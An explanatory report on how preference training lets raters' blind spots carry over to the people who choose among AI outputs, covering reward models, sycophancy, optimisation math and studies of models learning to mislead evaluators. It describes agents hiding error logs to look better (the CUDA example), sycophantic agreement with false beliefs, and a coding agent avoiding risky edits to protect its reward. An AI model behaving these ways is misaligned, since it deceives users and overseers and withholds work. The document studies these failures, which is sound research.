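# Shared blind spots between preference raters and the person who chooses among AI outputs

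## Preference training and the person who chooses among its outputs

Many AI models learn partly from human judgement. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Once the model is in use, another person often decides which of its answers to keep. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug that appears only when two processes access the same data at once. The assistant returns four patches, each with a short explanation, and all four contain the same mistake. Programmers rarely notice this mistake when they read code, and the people whose comparisons trained the assistant rarely noticed it either. The programmer reads the patches, picks the most convincing one and puts the mistake into the product.

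Real products let a person select from what an AI proposes. The forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* quotes OpenAI's announcement that its coding agent Codex could produce several responses to one task so that the user could pick the best approach. According to *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026), a user can ask for one to four attempts, each made by a separate agent, and then inspect the proposed changes attempt by attempt. Other products make one suggestion, which the user accepts or rejects.

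The person can reject a bad proposal before anything happens, so people often regard this arrangement as safe. But rejection prevents harm only if the person recognises that the proposal is bad, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A programmer who cannot see the mistake in any of the four patches will choose on other grounds, such as the clarity of the explanation.

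Two groups of people judge an AI model's outputs. *Raters* judge them so that developers can train the model, and *live choosers* accept, reject or pick among them when the model is in use. A judge's *blind spot* is a kind of error that the judge usually accepts. A blind spot is *shared* if raters and live choosers both usually accept that kind of error.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method of training on raters' judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate good answers that people wrote. This produces the *base policy*, a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Imitation is limited because good written answers are expensive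 and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example to copy. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so developers next show raters two outputs for the same prompt and record which one they prefer.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised the user to check recent sources. The rater preferred the longer answer, which was also the correct one. The record holds only the preference, so it is unclear whether the rater chose that answer for the name, the length or the cautious tone.

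Developers then fit a *reward model* to many such records. Often they take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. The standard formula linking scores to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The formula predicts that raters prefer A 50% of the time if the scores are equal, about 73% if A leads by one point, and about 88% if A leads by two. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

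This formula has no term for correctness. If a correct patch and a broken one look equally good, and raters miss the mistake and split evenly, the best fit gives both patches the same score. If the broken patch reads better and wins 73% of the comparisons, the best fit scores it one point higher.

In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples answers from the model, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring answers more probable. It aims to maximise

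average r(x, y) − τ × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

where x is a prompt and y an answer that the new policy gives to it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved. For each answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over the answers that the new policy gives. The number τ sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty by the imperfection of the reward model: without it, the policy may drift far from where it began and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. The penalty does not distinguish good movement from bad, however. It charges the same for a move towards better answers as for an equally large move towards answers that only score better.

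Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they depend on the raters just as much.

Best-of-N is an alternative that leaves the model unchanged. A program draws N answers from the base policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the top one. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, much as a lower τ does in training. The programmer with four patches is doing best-of-4 by hand, using their own judgement instead of a reward model's score. If the patches came from a model trained with RLHF, a proxy for human judgement has already shaped them before the programmer sees them.

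### Correctness, approval and the proxy for approval

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities. *Correctness* is whether the output is right. Establishing it typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. *Approval* is a person's verdict that the output is right or preferable, and in practice it usually comes from one person with limited time. The reward model's score is an automatic *proxy* for approval, used because asking a person about every output during training would also cost too much. For the patches, correctness is whether the code works in every situation where it will be used, and approval is whether the programmer accepts it.

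Training can produce outputs that score well on a proxy but that people would not approve of. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model from 2017 that learned to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, by producing barely readable text. A user would reject such a summary at a glance, so the safety claim holds in this case. Training can also produce outputs that people approve of but that are wrong. These outputs look right to the kind of person who judged them in training, so a user who judges the same way has no reason to reject them.

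An early example of that gap appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons. An evaluator without special expertise watched pairs of short clips of behaviour and chose the clip in each pair that was closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward function from these choices and trained on it. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time.

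OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluator approved, so the learned reward favored this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth. They also acknowledged that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

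A second evaluator watching through the same camera would probably have approved the false grasp too, while one with a side view would have caught it at once. The solution was therefore to change what the evaluator could see, since adding evaluators with the same view would have helped little. Wen and colleagues later looked for the same problem in language models, using evaluators who had three to ten minutes to judge each output.

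### Who rates and who chooses

Most raters of large commercial models are paid contractors. Brokers such as Mercor and Surge recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to write prompts and grade outputs for companies including OpenAI and Meta, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies in real conversations, and that Anthropic confirmed it also uses human review to improve its models. The OpenAI contractors summarise the user's goal and then score several versions of the reply from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. They look at tone, flattery and whether the reply answers the question. They flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly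 read by humans to improve responses*, which infers that other teams probably grade it.

Raters often work under time limits. One who rated Google's Gemini models for the contractor GlobalLogic told the Guardian that her time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, during which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces her account. A communications expert told Bianet that her client sharply cut the time per task and that she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over the limit.

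Some raters do the work badly. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their rating. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes another contractor, who had worked for several firms and described either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Random choices weaken the training signal without pushing it towards any particular error. For shared blind spots, a mistake that most diligent raters miss in 15 minutes is worse, because it biases their judgements in the same direction.

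Live choosers are a far more mixed group. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users, and Cox notes that people treat it as a therapist, a professional assistant or a friend. Their position differs from a rater's in several ways, and the differences do not all point in one direction:

- **Time.** No employer sets a timer, but nobody pays for checking either. A live chooser can spend a week testing a patch or accept it in a second.
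- **Information.** The contractor on Project Lily sees an anonymised conversation and a summary of the user's past exchanges. The live chooser knows what the answer is for and can run the patch on the actual code. On the other hand, people often ask because they do not know the answer, and a lawyer grading legal answers may know far more than the client who reads them.
- **Stakes.** A rater's mistake has little effect on the rater, whereas the live chooser has to live with the result, and may learn from it later that the choice was wrong.

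What developers want from raters also affects how closely the two groups resemble each other. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles in which raters extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Developers need experts if they want evidence about a difficult factual matter, but a random or representative sample if they want raters to have authority. A pool that represents the public well will tend to have the same blind spots as the public.

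In some products, the users who choose among outputs are also the raters. The code editor Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how Cursor trains the feature on those key presses. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Jain et al. treat a low acceptance rate as a sign of too many incorrect suggestions. That is reasonable for errors that programmers notice, but a suggestion they accept because they overlooked an error still counts as a success.

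Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor address part of this worry in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They apply the method to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, and argue that real users with work to finish are harder to fool than a benchmark. They measure, among other things, whether an edit stays in the codebase. This is more informative than the user's first click because some mistakes come to light within hours. But they acknowledge that their argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. At one point Composer began to ask more clarifying questions and avoid risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it did not write. The developers caught this by monitoring how often it made edits.

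### What human preferences still contribute in 2026

Human preference is now one training signal among several. Where a program can check an answer, as with a math problem that has a known solution or code that comes with tests, developers can reward correct answers without anyone judging how they look. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training recipe from Amazon that combines several signals. After an initial stage of imitation, the model trains on reasoning and coding problems with automatic checks, then on following instructions with another AI model as judge, and then on tool use in three stages. RLHF comes last, for open-ended quality that no program can verify. Chang and colleagues chose this order because a learned preference reward is the easiest to exploit, and putting it last shortens the time the model spends training on that reward.

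Amazon collected no new human judgements for the recipe. The final stage used an existing open reward model, so human preferences entered indirectly. This stage still raised the model's win rate on creative writing prompts, as judged by an AI, from about 39% to 53%. Chang and colleagues found that the reward model could not reliably assess prompts with complex constraints, and they left such prompts out of this stage.

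This is one recipe, which Amazon built from public parts. According to IBTimes Australia, some of OpenAI's rating projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, which suggests that leading companies still pay for new human judgement. Raters' opinions therefore probably matter least where a program can test the answer and most where quality is open-ended, as in advice, explanation and writing. In those areas, the person choosing among outputs usually has no automatic test either and has to rely on judgement, as the raters did. When does that person's choice add a new check rather than repeat the raters' check?

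## How raters' weaknesses become features of the trained outputs

A person choosing among AI outputs is most useful as a check when they can see the errors that reach them. Training affects which errors reach them, because it makes whatever raters reward more common, and raters reward several things besides correctness. Researchers have measured some of these preferences and found that a few are strong and others are surprisingly weak, though even a weak preference can matter once training optimises for it.

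### What raters reward besides correctness

The clearest evidence concerns assertive tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some outputs, they added a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers scored the outputs for quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive each output sounded.

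Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, where 1 would be a perfect match. That doesn't establish a bias, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The error marks are more telling, because the three researchers also checked a subset of the outputs themselves:

| Tone the model was told to adopt | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
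|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative outputs contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them, even though the instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers acknowledge that their own check is not a neutral standard, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors, which take more work to notice than a refusal, lowered it much less.

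Raters also favour answers that agree with the user. This can produce sycophancy, agreeing with or affirming a user against the facts or sound judgement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a dataset Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the choice. The features predicted 71% of choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

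Sharma and colleagues then tested the harmful case with 266 common misconceptions. Without internet access, crowdworkers compared an answer that convincingly supported the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, which learned partly from human judgements, scored the answer supporting the misconception higher for 45% of the hardest ones. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery cannot explain their mistakes; some could not tell which of two convincing answers was true.

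More recent work suggests that raters have only a weak general preference for agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to record how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In hh-rlhf, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of this preference is harmless because the user is often right.

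The datasets differ most where agreement is wrong. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The strength of the bias therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what developers ask of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that sycophancy can arise less directly. If users in a dataset are mostly right, raters reward agreement for good reasons, but the reward model may still learn to reward agreement in general.

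Length and formatting are easy to measure but hard to interpret, since a longer answer may be more complete. According to *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), people and GPT-4 both prefer longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 decisive votes on French answers from 116 models. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning. Many of the other associations overlapped because longer answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text.

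These effects can be tiny in individual comparisons. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. But training can turn a mild preference into a large change. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model that scored longer answers higher. Its answers became substantially longer than the ones the reward model was trained on, and contained far more headers, bold text and lists.

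A preference for longer answers can also coincide with a preference for worse ones. In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with quality on the criteria that matter for patient safety. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models also often favour vague answers, with broad statements that touch on many aspects of a question, over concrete information that answers it. A vague answer also makes fewer specific claims that a reader could find wrong.

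Raters' preferences may also be less firm than their recorded choices suggest. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one the person had chosen. Participants noticed 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness. One participant had picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

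This result suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch their mistakes. It does not show that the original choices were wrong, because the swap came after them. Participants also could not compare the two answers again, since the page showed only one, and some may have noticed the swap without saying so.

Unstable preferences add noise to the training data, and Wu tested the effect of noise by randomly reversing some of the labels in hh-rlhf. With 10% reversed, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by less than one percentage point, which a routine quality check would probably miss. With 50% reversed, the labels carried no information, yet the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Careless rating may therefore bias a reward model toward surface features when it learns little else. Picking the best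 of up to 64 answers with the model trained on the half-reversed labels was no better than picking at random, although the scores of the selected answers kept rising. Reversing the 30% of comparisons that were closest did far more damage than reversing the 30% that were clearest, and a comparison between a convincing error and a correct answer is likely to be close.

### Errors outside the rater's view

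All of these biases concern text that the rater can read. AI agents also do work that raters never see, such as running commands in the background. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. In its model, a rater sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. The rater tends to prefer the observation with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as judgements of what actually happened. Even with unlimited data, it therefore maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks to the rater on average, which may differ from how good it is.

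Lang and colleagues measure the difference in both directions. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which behaviour looks better than it is, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse. They then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the reference, and the average overestimation error is higher.
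- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower, but the policy achieves less of what the rater really wants. The agent pays too much to make its good behaviour visible.

"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater. It doesn't require the model to intend anything.

Lang and colleagues prove a result for the case where each state of the world always produces the same observation. If training settles on a best-looking policy that is not truly the best, that policy shows at least one of the two failures relative to a truly best policy that is not among the best-looking ones. The proof uses the fact that apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so overestimation must go up or underestimation must go down. The same problem affects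 direct preference optimization.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. It can run the installation normally, which logs success or failure, or add a command that hides error messages. A successful installation is worth 11 in total, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5, since the rater dislikes hidden errors. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

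If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Suppose the rater considers both equally likely. This log then looks worth halfway between 1 and −5, which is −2. The three sensible plans compare as follows:

| Plan | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
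| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this rater's preferences selects the third plan, a case of deceptive inflation, even though the rater already gives even odds to a hidden failure. With these values, the rater would prefer the normal log only if they put the probability of a hidden failure above five in six.

Making the rater more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which has a true value of 1, but stopping looks to the rater like a hidden failure and seems worth −4.4. Attempting the installation with a normal log is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so training selects it. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail because this is the only way to show that it isn't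 hiding anything, which is called overjustification.

Developers who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues simulated this correction in four cases, and it produced the best policy in three. It failed in the first case above, where the installation succeeds half the time. Training still selected the plan that hides any error. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers cannot tell from the rater's preferences how much reward each version deserves. A live chooser who reads the same log is in the same position as the rater, but one who tries to use CUDA will soon discover if it is missing.

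### How optimisation magnifies a reward gap

A bias in the reward affects outputs only when training or selection acts on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such training or selection makes a flaw more common. The paper is about sycophancy, but its central results apply to any flaw that an answer either has or lacks.

RLHF trades reward against distance from the base policy, at a price τ. Shapira and colleagues use β = 1/τ, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. If training finds the exact optimum, the result is the base policy tilted towards high rewards:

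new probability of y = base probability of y × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers to prompt x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. An extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to other answers if β is 1, and about 7.4 times as likely if β is 2. In this idealised picture, training only changes the frequency of answers that the base policy could already give.

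Now let g be 1 for an answer with the flaw and 0 for an answer without it. The covariance theorem gives the change in how often the flaw occurs:

share of flawed answers after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base policy's answers, is positive if flawed answers get larger weights on average than the others. It equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of flawed answers before training, m₁ is the average weight of flawed answers and m₀ is the average weight of the others. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost always or almost never makes the error. A model that reliably gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, therefore has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

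When optimisation is weak (β is small), e^(βr) is approximately 1 + βr, so the condition depends only on average rewards. The *reward gap* is the average reward of answers with the flaw minus the average reward of answers without it. If the gap is positive, weak optimisation makes the flaw more common.

Strong optimisation depends more on rare, very high scores. Suppose every flawed answer earns 1, while 90% of the others earn 0 and 10% earn 5. Flawed answers earn 0.5 more on average (1 against 0.5), so weak optimisation makes the flaw more common. Once β exceeds about 0.3, however, the answers that earn 5 gain so much weight that the flaw becomes less common than it was at the start. Conversely, errors that score badly on average can become more common under strong optimisation if a few of them are very persuasive.

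Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Then:

share of flawed answers after selection − share before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This formula depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. With N = 4, an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely as before, and one at the very top becomes four times as likely. The formula describes the sampling procedure exactly, whereas the tilted policy is an idealisation of training.

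The reward gap comes from the raters' comparisons. For sycophancy, the important comparisons are *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, don't show which kind raters prefer. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two answers' scores. If that model fits the raters perfectly, a positive average means a positive reward gap. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the fit is imperfect, a positive average guarantees a positive gap only when it is large enough compared with the model's average error on mixed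 pairs.

Weak optimisation can reduce sycophancy even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are subtle and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are blatant and lose 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of comparisons with corrections, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.09. The reward gap is therefore negative, and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy by removing the blatant cases. The subtler agreeing answers still score above the corrections, so they become more common.

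Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would favour agreement with a false belief. An agreeing answer may feel kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who does not share the belief. Or the rater may hold the same misconception as the user, which is a shared blind spot in the strictest sense. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, is consistent with this. But it is weak evidence, because the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

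Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. On prompts that express a false belief, developers subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

When the penalty is above zero, it returns agreement to exactly its level in the base policy. The resulting policy is closer to what ordinary RLHF would have produced than any other policy that does not increase agreement. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a single penalty for all such prompts, which holds agreement steady on average. They did not test the correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

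Penalising a model for agreeing with a mistaken user requires detecting the agreement and knowing that the user is wrong. Agreement usually shows in the text, though an answer can also endorse a claim by omission, and training may reinforce answers that the detector misjudges. Many other flaws are much harder to penalise. For example, penalising a subtle programming mistake would require a detector that finds it, and developers who had one could use it to reward correct code directly.

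### A test with public reward models

To measure how often the reward gap is positive in practice, Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer. One user, for instance, thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate and to correct the user. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

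On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the error had a higher average score than answers that corrected it. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

Next, a different language model answered the prompts without either instruction, and a reward model picked the best of N answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the rest. Part of this result follows from the theorem, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the theorem does not guarantee that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers will predict how selection changes another model's ordinary answers, and in this experiment the gap did predict it. A version of the second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before reinforcement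 learning.

The gap in this test may partly reflect style, because the instruction to support the user may have produced more encouraging answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth. At least one prompt, which asks about the model's favourite colour, contains no factual error. The reward models were also small compared with those that leading companies use. Even if style explains part of the gap, the reward still favours the wrong answer, which is a problem for a live chooser with the same taste in style.

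Earlier results from Sharma and colleagues are consistent with a bias that varies from case to case. Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so preference training was not its only source.

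"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" measured how much sycophancy a better judge could have removed. A model was instructed to be sycophantic, and a judge selected the best of its 4,096 answers for each of the hardest misconceptions. When the judge was the Claude 2 reward model, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. With a judge that always preferred truthful answers, this fell to about 25%, so the reward model often ranked a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

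### When accuracy rises and errors become harder to catch

Sycophancy is one flaw, but a live chooser faces many kinds of error, some much easier to see than others. A small example shows how the tilted policy changes such a mixture. Suppose 60% of a base policy's answers are correct, 30% are visibly wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. Correct answers earn a reward of 1, visible errors earn 0 and convincing errors earn 1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rewards imply only a slight bias, with raters preferring a convincing error to a correct answer about 55% of the time. Let β be 2.

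| Kind of answer | Share before training | Reward r | Weight e^(2r) | Share × weight | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 1 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 76% |
| Visibly wrong | 30% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 5% |
| Convincingly wrong | 10% | 1.2 | 11.02 | 1.10 | 19% |

The products in the fifth column sum to Z = 5.84, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Training has made the model considerably more accurate but has also nearly doubled the share of convincing errors.

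Suppose the person choosing among outputs reads each answer and accepts 20% of the visible errors and 90% of the convincing ones. Before training, 40 of every 100 answers are wrong, and the person accepts 15 of them (6 visible errors and 9 convincing ones). After training, 24 are wrong, but the person accepts 18 (1 visible and 17 convincing). The *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right, doubles from 37.5% to 75%.

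The outcome depends largely on whether raters prefer convincing errors or merely fail to notice them. If they cannot tell a convincing error from a correct answer, both earn 1. The table below adds this case and one in which developers penalize convincing errors, using the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived for agreement.

| Case | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected | False positive rate |
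|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 15% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Convincing errors earn 1.2 | 76% | 18% | 6% | 75% |
| Convincing errors earn 1 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 70% |
| Convincing errors earn 1.2, minus a penalty of 0.37 | 84% | 10% | 6% | 65% |

If raters only fail to notice convincing errors, training leaves fewer undetected errors than before, and the user is better off. In this example, undetected errors increase only if convincing errors earn more than about 1.08, so raters would have to actively prefer them, at least slightly.

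The false positive rate rises in every case, because training removes visible errors much faster than convincing ones. It would stop rising only if convincing errors were rewarded no more than visible ones and raters recognised them as errors. Even with the penalty, the rate rises, because convincing errors stay at their original 10% of answers while visible errors fall from 30% to about 6%.

A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch. Before training, the chooser caught 25 errors in every 100 answers, and afterwards they catch about 6. A chooser who remembers catching most of the model's mistakes may now trust their review too much. Approval rates can also mislead the developers. If the chooser accepts every correct answer, approval can rise from 75% to about 94%, although only 76% of answers are correct after training.

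Best-of-N selection can have a harsher effect, because it depends only on rank. If convincing errors earn 1.2, a single convincing error among the N answers always wins:

| Answers drawn (N) | Correct answer selected | Visible error selected | Convincing error selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 72% | 9% | 19% |
| 4 | 65% | 1% | 34% |
| 8 | 43% | less than 0.1% | 57% |

Accuracy improves at first because a second draw often replaces a visible error with a correct answer, but by N = 8 it is lower than where it started. If convincing errors instead score exactly 1, the same as correct answers, and the program breaks ties at random, best-of-4 selects a correct answer 85% of the time. A slight preference for convincing errors therefore matters much more than a failure to notice them when the program selects from many answers. The same is true when a person chooses among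 several answers by ranking them as the raters would.

The rewards and acceptance rates in this example are invented, and real errors do not fall neatly into two kinds. To test whether training raises people's false positive rate in practice, researchers need people to judge answers the model gave before and after training to questions with known correct answers.

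## The experiment with time-limited judges and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues ran such a test with 45 people and two language models, and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. People approved more of the models' wrong answers after preference training than before, although the models were hardly more accurate. Three researchers who wanted to build on the experiment later found serious faults in part of the training. These faults affect some of the results much more than others.

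### Two tasks with known answers

One task tested reading comprehension with QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Three to five people without a time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept only that answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one of the two and argue for it.

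The evaluators were 35 native English speakers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each saw the question, both choices, the model's answer and argument, and the text, and had three minutes to decide which choice was correct. At 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, the text was too long to read carefully in full in that time.

The other task used APPS, a collection of competition-style programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to judge each program. They could write their own tests and run the program on them.

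These evaluators had better conditions than many paid raters. Wen and colleagues began with 45 readers and 20 programmers, and after a practice round they dropped those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or appeared to be using ChatGPT. Evaluators earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a correct verdict on a reading question, and up to $9 for a correct verdict on a program. They rated their confidence that an output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They did not know which version of the model had produced the output.

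### Three substitutes for raters

Wen and colleagues did not train on the evaluators' verdicts, so the evaluators stand in for the person who chooses among AI outputs. They used three different rewards to stand in for the preference raters.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, each against a different reward model. The *task-specific* reward model was trained to imitate verdicts from an earlier debate experiment, in which people without a time limit had judged arguments written by humans or by GPT-4. The *general* reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

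For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule. In a pilot study, the evaluators had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and had avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The rule therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, and 0 to any other. The researchers defined the simplest tests as those the model's programs passed most often before reinforcement learning.

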